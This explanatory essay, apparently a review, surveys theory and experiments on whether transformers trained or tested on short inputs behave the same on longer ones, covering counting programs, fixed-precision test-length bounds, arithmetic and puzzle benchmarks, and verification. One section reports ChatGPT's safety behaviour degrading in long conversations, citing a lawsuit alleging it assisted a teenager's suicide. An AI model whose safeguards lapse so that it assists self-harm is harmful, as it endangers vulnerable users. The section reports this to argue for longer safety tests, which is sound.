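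Yang and colleagues reply that their learner sees all the strings up to some length and fits them perfectly, so ordinary training on limited data should do worse. This is right about a guarantee for all C-RASP programs, but not necessarily about a particular task, where training may favour the right program for reasons outside the theorem. They also offer the theorem as one reason why trained transformers eventually fail on long inputs. That seems doubtful for the experiments they mention, in which models trained on inputs of 40 or 50 symbols did well on inputs of up to a few hundred. If a network fails at length 1,000, tests of that length can expose the fault, so finding it does not require tests of uncomputable length.

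*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives some evidence about what training favours. It studies a learner called Guess & Check, which draws weights at random until it finds a network that fits all the training examples. This learner tends to pick functions that many different settings of the weights produce, and Henry and colleagues treat it as an imperfect stand-in for the same tendency in gradient descent. If Guess & Check approximates that tendency well, training should rarely produce a network that depends on finely tuned equalities.

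Their theorems, which are about transformers that also round inside attention, only partly support the objection. When a large network learns a simple function, Guess & Check needs fewer examples than a learner that might choose any network that fits. But the guarantee begins at the same length for both learners, because that length has to cover every network of the given size. In their experiments with ordinary training on three families of small tasks, harder tasks required longer training strings, while the network's size made relatively little difference. The worst-case lengths may therefore be much longer than necessary for trained networks.

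Turning the objection into a guarantee would require a property that trained networks have and the equation programs lack, a way to check whether a given network has it, and a computable bound on test length for all networks that do. The smoothness that Izzo and colleagues assume is one candidate, but the layer normalisation standard in current transformers can violate it. Rounding inside attention is more promising because real hardware always rounds, and rounding makes the required test length computable, though exponential in the network's size.

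## Test lengths for transformers with fixed precision

The transformers without a computable test length can count exactly because nothing rounds the totals inside attention. If those totals also have a fixed number of bits, the transformers can count exactly only up to some threshold. Softmax shares add up to 1, and a fixed-precision format has a smallest positive number, so only a limited number of shares can be above zero. The smallest positive number in the standard 16-bit format is $2^{-24}$, so a position can attend to at most 16,777,216 positions. If it spreads its attention equally over too many, every share rounds to zero and attention outputs zero.

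Fixed precision severely limits what transformers can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that with a constant number of bits, transformers can compute no more than constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, even if their vectors get longer with the input. They therefore cannot compute parity. But the functions they can compute are simple enough for a tester to calculate how long the tests must be.

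### Automata that never go back

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) identifies exactly which languages fixed-precision transformers recognise when they have no positional encodings and each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself. These are the languages of finite automata that may stay in a state for any number of symbols but never return to a state they have left.

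The following automaton accepts strings of a's and b's that begin with a and contain a b somewhere later.

| State | On reading a | On reading b | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to "a first" | go to "b first" | no |
| a first | stay | go to "complete" | no |
| b first | stay | stay | no |
| Complete | stay | stay | yes |

No string, however long, makes this automaton change state more than twice. The parity machine, by contrast, returns to "even" at every second 1. An automaton that accepts strings ending in b also has to return to states it has left, so these transformers can check the first symbol of a string but not the last. To check whether the first symbol is a, they look for an a with nothing before it.

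Attention produces this one-way behaviour because the set of earlier tokens only grows. Once a fact such as "there is an earlier b" becomes true, it stays true. Deeper layers can use more complicated facts, such as "there is an earlier b with an a before it", and these are also permanent because later tokens never change the vectors of earlier ones. The same is true of facts about counts up to a threshold, such as "there are at least three earlier b's". With fixed precision, finitely many such facts determine everything the network does, and the automaton's state records which of them have become true.

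Rounding seems to prevent a network from detecting even these permanent facts, since it can't detect an earlier b once there are too many b's. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. As an extreme case, suppose that attention fails whenever it has to cover more than one token, and that the input is babab.

| | b | a | b | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer finds an earlier b | no | yes | yes | no | no |
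| Token is a b, and the first layer found one | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Second layer finds an earlier token with "yes" in the row above | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| At least one layer found something | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is right at every position, even though the first layer stops working when there are too many b's. This failure limits the first layer to marking only a few tokens, which the second layer can always find.

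Li and Cotterell also trained transformers of this kind on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with 15 runs for each language. At least one run classified every test string correctly for each of the five languages inside the class. No run did so for the languages outside it, where the best accuracy was 52.1 per cent on parity, 64.8 on checking the last symbol, and 87.7 on recognising repetitions of "ab". An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, learned all the languages from the same data.

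Rounding can't explain the very close match with the theory, because the networks used 32-bit numbers and the strings were far too short for attention to fail. Something else, perhaps training, must have favoured the one-way languages. The boundary may also be less sharp than it appears in these results. Henry and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers generalised to longer strings on majority and on brackets nested to a limited depth, both outside the class.

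### An exponential bound, and why it can't be much lower

Yang and colleagues describe the same class of languages with a restricted version of C-RASP, in which programs can add counts and compare the total with a constant but cannot subtract one count from another. These programs cannot perform the multiplication check used to prove the uncomputability theorem, because that check must compare two unbounded counts.

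The test length for two such programs comes from a third program that accepts a string when exactly one of the two does. The third program's counts can be rewritten as statements about the past. For example, "at least three b's" becomes "a b, with a b before it, with another b before that". If a formula made of such statements accepts at least one string, then by a theorem of temporal logic it accepts one whose length is polynomial in the size of the formula. However, the rewriting can make the program exponentially longer, because a limit of one million takes 20 bits to write down but needs about a million nested clauses. The test length is therefore exponential in the size of the original programs.

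A simple program shows that this bound is the best possible in general. Suppose the alphabet contains only the symbol a, and the program accepts a string when it has exactly *n* a's. If *n* is a million, the program gives a different answer from one that always answers no only on the string of a million a's. Each extra bit in *n* roughly doubles the length at which the two programs differ.

The bound for transformers is exponential too. According to Yang and colleagues, a one-layer transformer with *p*-bit numbers can recognise the strings that contain at least $2^p$ a's. It would reject every string shorter than 65,536 symbols if it used 16 bits, or about 4.3 billion if it used 32.

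### How far two transformers must agree

Henry and colleagues express the test length in terms of the network's dimensions. They compare a "student", which is the trained network, with a "teacher", a transformer that gives the right answers. Both have fixed precision and no positional encodings. If their outputs agree on every string of up to *C* symbols, they agree on every string, where *C* is the smaller of

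$$C_0 = b_{\text{student}} + b_{\text{teacher}} + 1, \qquad \text{where } b = r \, L \, D \, |\mathbb{F}|^{D_h+1}$$

$$C_1 = \binom{r L_{\text{student}} + |\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|}$$

Each network has its own value of *b*. *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the length of the vectors, and $D_h$ is the length of the shorter vectors used in each attention head. $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of values a stored number can have, and |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet. *r* is a number large enough that adding *r* copies of any positive value causes an overflow.

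The proof uses an automaton that follows both networks as they read a string. When their outputs first differ, it enters a state called "disagree" and stays there. The automaton never returns to a state it has left, because it keeps track of the same kind of permanent facts as before. In a shortest string that leads to "disagree", every symbol changes the automaton's state, since deleting a symbol that didn't would give a shorter string that also leads there. The string is therefore no longer than the largest number of state changes the automaton can make.

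$C_0$ is a limit on that number, found by counting the facts that attention can use. A head's output depends on the current query and on how many earlier tokens have each combination of a key and one coordinate of the value. There are $|\mathbb{F}|^{D_h}$ possible keys, $D_h$ coordinates and $|\mathbb{F}|$ possible values for each coordinate, and every count matters only up to *r*. Adding these up over all heads and layers of both networks, plus one for the move to "disagree", gives the formula. $C_1$ depends instead on how deeply the facts can nest. Each layer adds at most *r* levels of "with an earlier token such that", and with a small alphabet the record of what has happened at these levels can change only a limited number of times.

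This bound is much smaller than the one for general automata, which grows with the number of states. An automaton that tracks 100 yes-or-no facts may have $2^{100}$ states, but if the facts can only change from false to true, there are at most 100 changes in total.

Even so, the lengths are enormous. With 8-bit values and heads of dimension 64, the factor $|\mathbb{F}|^{D_h+1}$ alone is

$$256^{65} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{156}$$

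If both networks have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and *r* is 1,000, $C_0$ is about $10^{165}$. $C_1$ doesn't depend on the size of the vectors, so it can be much smaller. It is about 512 million for a two-symbol alphabet, but more than $10^{23{,}000}$ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. For that vocabulary, the smaller number, $C_0$, is the one that matters.

Henry and colleagues say that their results predict how the requirements grow, but do not yet give realistic numbers for specific tasks and models. They attribute this mainly to the constants that depend on $\mathbb{F}$, and suggest that very coarse rounding might help. Coarser rounding would have to be combined with other improvements, because with only five possible values and the same heads, the factor is still about $10^{45}$.

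The required test length must depend to some extent on precision. Henry and colleagues construct two two-layer networks for a one-symbol alphabet. Both check for an earlier token, and their attention fails when there are more than *k* earlier tokens. One network has the second-layer repair and answers yes at every position from the second onwards. The other lacks the repair and goes back to answering no at position $k+2$. In the number formats they use, *k* is about a quarter of the number of available values, so with 16 bits the two networks would agree on about the first 16,000 positions. The network without the repair has the same kind of fault as the majority program with the overflowing eight-bit counter.

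A small *C* would not make testing easy either, because the lemma requires agreement on *every* string up to that length. Moore's combination lock also belongs to this class, because it never returns to an earlier state.

### When a small error rate carries over to longer strings

Testers who can accept a few errors do not have to try every string. Suppose that student and teacher disagree on at most a fraction ε of all strings up to length *K*. Henry and colleagues prove that they then disagree on less than 3ε of all strings up to any greater length, provided that

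$$K \ge |\Sigma|\left(C + \ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\ln^2\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + 2C\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}}\right)$$

With two symbols, *C* = 100 and ε = 1 per cent, a *K* of 271 is enough.

The proof uses random strings in which every symbol is equally likely. Unless the automaton has reached a state it can never leave, at least one symbol moves it forward, so a random symbol moves it forward with probability at least 1/|Σ|. After *K* symbols, the probability that it can still move is at most ε. If it can no longer move, the networks have either already disagreed or never will. The probability that they have already disagreed is less than 2ε, because considering only strings of exactly *K* symbols at most doubles the error rate. Adding the cases where the automaton can still move gives a total of less than 3ε.

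Without any assumption about the network, random tests at one length give no information about the next length. For transformers with fixed precision they do, but only about random strings, whose later symbols hardly ever matter. A fault like the combination lock's affects about one random string in $3 \times 10^{23}$, so it fits within the permitted error even though someone who knows the combination can trigger it every time.

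A similar calculation shows how the length of the training strings affects the number of samples a learner needs. Let $N_0$ be the number of samples that would be enough if their length were unlimited. For strings of up to *K* symbols, the sufficient number is $N_0$ divided by the probability that at least *C* of *K* random symbols move the automaton forward, if each does so with probability 1/|Σ|. For two symbols and *C* = 20, this gives:

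| Maximum length *K* | Sufficient number of samples | Samples × length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 20 | 1,048,576 $N_0$ | 20,971,520 $N_0$ |
| 30 | 20 $N_0$ | 610 $N_0$ |
| 40 | 1.8 $N_0$ | 71 $N_0$ |
| 50 | 1.06 $N_0$ | 53 $N_0$ |
| 100 | 1.00 $N_0$ | 100 $N_0$ |

Doubling the length from 20 to 40 reduces the number of samples by a factor of more than 500,000. Beyond a length of about 50, longer strings use more symbols without much benefit. Henry and colleagues also construct tasks on which the average error cannot fall faster than this, apart from a constant factor, so the trade-off isn't just an artefact of their proof.

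The same applies to a tester who draws strings at random. Suppose a fault appears only after a chain of 20 forward steps, and one of the two symbols advances the chain at each step. The fault then affects about one in a million strings of 20 symbols, but more than half of strings of 40. A tester with a fixed total number of symbols should therefore use fewer, longer strings until they are long enough for such chains to finish.

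### Three families of tasks

Henry and colleagues tested these predictions with ordinary training and 32-bit numbers. In the first family of tasks, the network has to detect whether a string begins with *a* and has at least *k* alternating blocks of *a*'s and *b*'s. In the second, it has to detect whether all *k* letters of an alphabet have appeared. In the third, it has to list the letters that have followed the current letter earlier in the string. For this third family, the network also has an attention head that attends only to the previous token.

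They ran every configuration with 10 random seeds and kept only the networks that fitted their training data perfectly. To measure the trade-off between the number and length of samples, they tested each network on 2,000 new strings five times as long as the training strings. A string counted as correct only if every answer at every position was right.

In all three families, larger values of *k* required longer training strings and more of them. Longer strings substantially reduced the number of samples needed, roughly as the theory predicts.

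This supports the shape of the trade-off but not the size of *C*. For the 15-letter alphabet, a random string of about 60 letters contains all of them roughly 80 per cent of the time. Five times that length is only 300, far below the theoretical lengths for 32-bit networks. Because the experimenters discarded imperfect runs, some results may come from a single seed out of ten. The experiments show what to expect from networks that have mastered their training data, on tasks that they can represent according to the theory.

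### Assumptions that deployed models break

Most language models use some form of positional information. Henry and colleagues cover one simple version, in which some heads see only the last *W* tokens. Such a network can check the last symbol of a string, because its memory of recent tokens can return to an earlier state. They can still prove a bound, but it is far worse. For networks with 32 layers and *W* = 128, the bound treats a random string in blocks of 4,097 symbols and, even with a two-symbol alphabet, guarantees only a $2^{-4097}$ probability of progress in each block.

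The rotary encodings that Qiao and colleagues analysed are harder to handle. In theory, a network can use them to determine whether a position's number is a multiple of three, for example, and automata can represent that. But Henry and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jerad, Svete, Li and Cotterell, *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, for the view that conventional rotary encodings behave more like a way of looking back a fixed distance. They add that these encodings may make generalisation to longer inputs worse.

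Real text is also far from random. The theory still holds when symbols have unequal probabilities that depend on the preceding text. It is enough, for example, that every symbol always has at least some fixed positive probability of coming next. In ordinary prose, most of the vocabulary is very unlikely to follow a given sentence, so that minimum would be tiny, and the necessary test length grows roughly in inverse proportion to it. The proof also relies on everything being settled early in a random string, whereas a long document can leave a question open until its last line.

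The lemma also idealises the arithmetic by assuming that a rounded sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, which isn't generally true of floating-point addition on real chips. Henry and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, mainly because it complicates their analysis of how many samples the learner needs.

Perhaps the most restrictive assumption is that the right answers come from a teacher that is a transformer of this kind and no larger than the student. For much of what people ask language models to do, nobody can write down the correct answers as a formal language, let alone show that a small transformer computes them. The assumption also fails for parity, because no such teacher exists at any size.

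## What trained models do on inputs longer than those tested

Addition is a convenient test of what a trained network does on longer inputs, because the right answer is easy to compute at any length. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained T5, an existing language model, on sums in which a label marked the place of each digit. The number 832, for example, became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". With these labels, T5 learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits almost perfectly. But versions with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters got every 20-digit sum wrong after training on numbers of up to 15 digits.

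Training on up to 50 digits gave better but erratic results on 60-digit numbers:

| Parameters in the model | Accuracy after training on up to 60 digits | Accuracy after training on up to 50 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| 220 million | 100% | 86.2% |
| 770 million | 99.9% | 44.2% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 98.8% |

Accuracy at the trained lengths always reached 100 per cent, so tests at those lengths would not have revealed these differences. As training continued, it stayed at 100 per cent while accuracy on longer numbers began to fall. Generating the training sums from a different random seed changed accuracy on longer numbers by 20 to 40 percentage points. Yang and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that more data and larger models often do not determine whether a network generalises to longer inputs. The results support the claim about data, since ten million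 examples worked no better than 100,000. The evidence on size is mixed, because the largest model did far better than the others at 60 digits.

In one wrong answer, a model trained on up to 30 digits and tested on 60 wrote the labels from 10e60 down to 10e38 in the right order, skipped to 10e27, a label that had occurred in training, and then continued correctly to the end.

A network can fail on longer inputs for several reasons. It may have learned a rule that works only at the trained lengths. It may have learned a good rule but fail to apply it at positions that never occurred in training. It may have a small error rate at each step, so that errors accumulate over a long calculation. Or the context manager may have removed text that the answer depends on. A low score at one length does not distinguish these causes, so the most useful experiments rule some of them out.

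### Parity with the length held fixed

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned (trained further on one task) four of Google's LaMDA language models to compute parity on strings of 10 to 21 bits. The models had between 244 million and 64 billion parameters. All four did well at those lengths and badly on longer strings, and model size made little difference.

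Anil and colleagues then kept every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s. After training on strings with 10 to 20 1s, a model was right every time within that range and no better than guessing outside it. The strings had no new positions or missing text, and the model wrote no intermediate steps in which errors could add up, so the remaining explanation is that it had learned the wrong rule. They suggest that it counted the 1s and chose an answer based on the total. If so, a table of eleven answers, one for each total in training, would have been enough.

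Fine-tuned models failed on longer strings even when they wrote out the running parity after each bit. They made mistakes in the first few steps, which they performed correctly when the whole string was short. Errors accumulating over many steps would not explain these early mistakes. In one control, Anil and colleagues added blank tokens to keep the total length and the distance to the relevant bit constant. This helped, but the models still had considerable trouble with longer strings.

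A LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters did much better when its prompt contained a few worked examples that described the bits as people flipping or not flipping a coin. After fine-tuning in this format, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant through the calculation, so a tester could estimate its accuracy on somewhat longer inputs from its error rate on shorter ones. Without such a pattern, good results at trained lengths were a poor guide to results at longer ones. Two models with the same architecture and training data, and nearly the same loss at trained lengths, could perform very differently on longer strings because of settings such as the learning rate.

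### Changing only the positional encoding

In *Repeat After Me* (2024), however, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 50 symbols, and their accuracy on longer strings depended strongly on the positional encoding. With an encoding called Hard-ALiBi, which restricts some attention heads to the most recent tokens, copying remained almost perfect up to 1,000 symbols. Huang and colleagues point out that such success depends on the strings not repeating short sequences of symbols.

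In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) added to each digit a vector that encodes the digit's place in the number. Transformers trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits then reached up to 99 per cent accuracy on 100-digit sums. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports on networks that compute parity by writing out intermediate steps, using a specially designed method of linking related positions. Replacing that method with either of two ordinary methods significantly worsened the results on longer strings.

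The positional encoding was at least part of the cause in these experiments, because changing it changed the result. But a better encoding would not have helped Anil and colleagues' model on 30-bit strings, because the model's training had already covered every position in those strings.

### Does C-RASP predict the results?

If transformers cannot easily represent the right rule for all lengths, the theory should predict which tasks fail. Huang and colleagues tested this on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, training small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and testing them on inputs of up to 150. They numbered positions from a random starting point in each example, so that training covered all the position vectors needed for the longer inputs. For the regular languages, they counted a string as correct only if the network's prediction was right at every symbol.

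The transformers generalised to longer strings on the 13 of the 17 languages that have programs in the extended version of C-RASP, the counting language, and failed on the other four. One of these four contains the strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last symbol other than e is a b. A finite automaton for this language needs only two states, so a language with few states can still be hard for transformers. The algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. For example, copying generalised when no symbol occurred twice, but not when symbols could repeat.

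Huang and colleagues chose the training settings by trying increasingly complex ones until the network did well on inputs of up to 100 symbols. Their results therefore show that a network can generalise on these tasks after some tuning, but not that every network with perfect training results will. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) uses longer inputs, up to 200 symbols in training and up to 500 in testing. Accuracy stayed high for regular languages with C-RASP programs and fell with length for the others, and the pattern was similar across random seeds.

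*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account so far. It also lists problems with the theory, including a variant of parity on which transformers do not generalise even when the variant's parameter is small.

Pretraining on huge amounts of text did not free GPT-2 from these limits. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. They considered only runs in which the training loss had fallen to zero. The model remained perfect on tasks with a C-RASP program, such as finding the symbol that follows the *first* occurrence of a given symbol, but made mistakes on tasks without one, such as finding the symbol that follows the *last* occurrence. The theory therefore predicted which tasks the model would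 get right on longer inputs, which scores at the training lengths could not do because every run had mastered those lengths.

Larger models showed a similar weakness without fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B copied strings of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly, even when symbols repeated. Veitsman and colleagues then gave Llama and Qwen models random paragraphs of Latin-like filler text to copy, about 500 tokens long. Copying errors nearly always began after a token that was followed by different tokens in different places. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, so a test using only ordinary prose would have missed the fault. The experiment shows where copying errors occur but not how often, because Veitsman and colleagues studied only outputs of about the right length and did not measure exact accuracy.

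*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) reports on existing language models fine-tuned to copy random strings of up to 50 symbols. Their accuracy was close to 100 per cent on short strings but collapsed abruptly at a length that differed from model to model. Every test string fitted in the context window, so missing text cannot explain the collapse.

### Long sums on commercial models

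In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models pairs of numbers to add, with 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits, and told them to write just the answer. Every model's accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. These models date from 2025, so we can infer little about current ones from the exact lengths, but the kinds of error are still useful.

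Some errors involved carrying. A model might carry a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or fail to carry from one that added up to 10. About a fifth of columns in random sums have one of these totals. For several models, the results were close to what one would expect if each such column went wrong independently with the same probability *p*, so that a sum with *k* of them is right with probability

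$$(1-p)^k$$

If *p* is 1 per cent, the model gets a typical 20-digit sum, with four such columns, right 96 per cent of the time, and a 100-digit sum, with twenty, right 82 per cent. When errors follow this pattern, tests on short sums predict results on longer ones.

GPT-5 mostly made a different kind of error, shifting one number sideways before adding. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits, leaving a shorter group at the end if the length isn't a multiple of three. A tester who tried only 30, 60 and 90 digits would therefore have overestimated its accuracy at the lengths in between.

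Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum. It still made errors when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Copying can also fail at greater lengths, so the tool reduces the problem but does not fully remove it.

Multiplication is harder because the number of digit-by-digit products grows with the square of the length. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50 per cent accuracy on numbers of up to 8 digits, while smaller models' accuracy fell sharply at 4 digits. All the models failed at 15 digits.

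### Calculations with thousands of steps

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and cannot correct mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With *s* at one half, a step accuracy of 99 per cent gives 69 steps and 99.9 per cent gives 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to explain why a small improvement on short tasks can mean a large one on long tasks. They tested it by having the model keep a running total. The prompt gave each word in a list a value between −99 and 99, and at every turn the model received a word and added its value to the total.

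Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth it had made at least one mistake in more than half the runs. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, so the formula was too optimistic. This could have happened because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. With the same length of text, they did worse as the number of errors in the history increased.

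Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 was unchanged even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many values a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If steps fail independently, these figures imply that GPT-5 makes one error in about 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,940. On a test of 100 single steps, each of these two models would get a perfect score about 95 per cent of the time or more. Such a test would hardly distinguish them, even though GPT-5 can add about five times as many values in a single turn at that accuracy.

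*The Illusion of Thinking*, a disputed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, reported that reasoning models fail sharply once puzzles become large enough, and that giving them the solution method barely helps. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs. It takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that made one random error per 10,000 moves on average would solve the ten-disk puzzle about 90 per cent of the time and the fifteen-disk puzzle about 4 per cent of the time. A model could therefore fail sharply on larger puzzles even if its method were correct and its error rate per move stayed constant.

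*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites a reply in which Opus and Lawsen found that the same models could write a Python function that produces the whole solution. If the function is correct, it works for every number of disks. The models could thus write a rule that covers every length, but they couldn't reliably carry it out themselves.

Small random errors are not the whole story, however. Pushkin and Abbé studied Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of *n* pieces must change places in $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. They gave the models the optimal strategy and no tools. In one condition, a separate call to the model produced each move, and the prompt contained the current board but no history. In another, the model made repeated attempts at each move until one answer led by three votes. They also tried a method in which the model looked eight moves ahead whenever its first attempts disagreed. GPT-5.2,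 at a low reasoning setting, solved the following percentages of puzzles:

| Pieces on each side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With voting and lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

With voting, the model solved every puzzle with 14 pieces on each side, none with 15, and nearly all with 16. Testing it at 14 would have given no warning of the failure at 15. It failed because it was wrong more than half the time on a few particular boards, so taking more votes only reinforced the mistake. Different models had trouble with largely different boards. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on every move with up to 12 disks, which is low enough for voting to work well.

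In these tests, the model had no history that could mislead it, and each call contained the whole board. Llama 4's queue system uses two-symbol calls, but here a larger puzzle produces boards that tests on smaller puzzles never included.

### Safeguards in long conversations

People also rely on language models to refuse some requests and to direct a person in distress to help, and these behaviors may fail in long conversations too. In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. An OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that the safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions where parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (*OpenAI Admits Safety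 Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*).

The model's weights don't change during a conversation, but the text it receives does. There are several possible explanations. Training may have included too few long conversations of this kind. The context manager may have dropped or shortened an early message that mattered. The model's own earlier replies may also affect later ones, as they did in the running totals. Sinha and colleagues cite research in which apparent personality shifted more in larger models over long conversations. Researchers could test whether earlier replies affect safeguards with an experiment like theirs, inserting good or bad replies into conversations of the same length.

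OpenAI has since reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 per cent. According to The Decoder, OpenAI put the updated model's reliability at over 95 per cent even in longer and more difficult conversations. The meaning of that figure depends on whether it counts replies or whole conversations. If 95 per cent of difficult replies are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 of them has only a 36 per cent chance of containing no failure. However, OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card (a document describing a model's safety tests) explains that the company deliberately tested hard cases, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

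These scores are also harder to extrapolate to longer inputs than scores on addition are. Experts have to judge whether each response is appropriate, and no theory like that of C-RASP predicts whether the behaviour will persist as conversations get longer. Testers therefore need to use conversations as long as the ones people have, including those where the danger becomes apparent only gradually.

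OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update for such cases. NeuronFeed, a secondary source, reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50 per cent in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16 per cent in those involving harm to others. A 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90, so it does not show how often the safeguards still fail. The update also uses "safety summaries", presumably notes that preserve relevant information from earlier text. In OpenAI's evaluations, they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. If the summaries determine what the model sees later, they are part of the context manager, and results from before the update describe a different system.

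## Evidence beyond tests: reading the weights and checking each answer

A developer can read a network's weights as well as test it. The weights are a complete and finite description of the network, so in principle they determine its answer to every input, including untested ones. The argument that finitely many tests can't establish how a network answers longer inputs assumes that the tester sees only answers, so it doesn't cover someone who reads the weights. It also doesn't apply if people check each answer as it arrives instead of trying to predict the network's behaviour.

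### Searching the weights for a bad input

The basic problem in formal verification is to decide, from a transformer's weights, whether some input, of any length, produces a particular output. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) explains that this problem is part of more practical ones. For example, a network might be meant to accept a file only if a value follows every key. Verifying this means searching for a file that the network accepts even though a key has no value after it. For parity, it means searching for a string on which the network and the two-state program disagree.

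Testing strings in order of length will eventually find one the network gets wrong, if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends unless someone can calculate a length by which the first mistake would have to occur. The weights give the network's exact size, but whether that length can be calculated from the size depends on the type of transformer.

For some types, no algorithm can calculate one. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange consider transformers that attend only to the highest-scoring positions and whose positional encodings contain each position's exact number. Their proof uses a puzzle in which tiles form a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. Rules limit which tiles may be side by side or one above the other. The puzzle fixes the first and last tiles but not the number of rows, and no algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether a solution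 exists.

A string can list the tiles row by row. The transformer computes each tile's row and column from its position, attends to the neighbouring tiles, and rejects the string if any pair breaks a rule. It therefore accepts some string exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so the verification problem is undecidable too. This holds even if the precision grows only in proportion to $\log n$.

Verification can be undecidable even for networks that ignore the order of their input. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) studies softmax transformers without positional encodings in which every position attends to the whole input. These networks can detect only how many times each symbol occurs, but they can compare polynomials in those counts. A two-layer network can accept exactly the strings whose counts solve a given polynomial equation, so the undecidability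 again follows from Hilbert's tenth problem.

Fixed precision makes the problem decidable, just as it makes test lengths computable. If the positional encodings also repeat, a network that produces the output on some input must produce it on an input whose length is at most exponential in a polynomial of the network's size. Any longer input can be shortened by cutting out a stretch without changing the answer, so a search can stop at that length.

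Hard attention, in which each position reads exactly one other position, can make the shortest bad input longer still. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, begin with a network that accepts only strings that count upwards in binary, such as

$$0000a\#\;0001b\#\;0010a\#\;\dots\;1111b\#$$

Each # attends to the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. The string has 96 symbols with four-bit numbers and about 23 million with 20-bit numbers, although the network grows only modestly. The letters can serve as cells of memory, with one complete count forming a row. Each cell can find the cell above it by looking for the most recent block with the same number. With *n*-bit numbers, a row has room for a second counter of $2^n$ bits. The network can be built to accept only if this second counter runs through all its values in order. For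 *n* = 10, that takes more than $10^{308}$ rows.

Solving an EXPSPACE-complete problem takes, in the worst case, memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size. For a problem in NEXPTIME, a machine can check a proposed solution in exponential time, though finding one may take much longer.

| Kind of transformer | Deciding whether any input triggers an output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attends equally to all highest-scoring positions, with exact position numbers | undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
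| Two softmax layers, no positional encodings, precision not fixed | undecidable | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
| Each position reads one other position | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Fixed precision, repeating positional encodings | in NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
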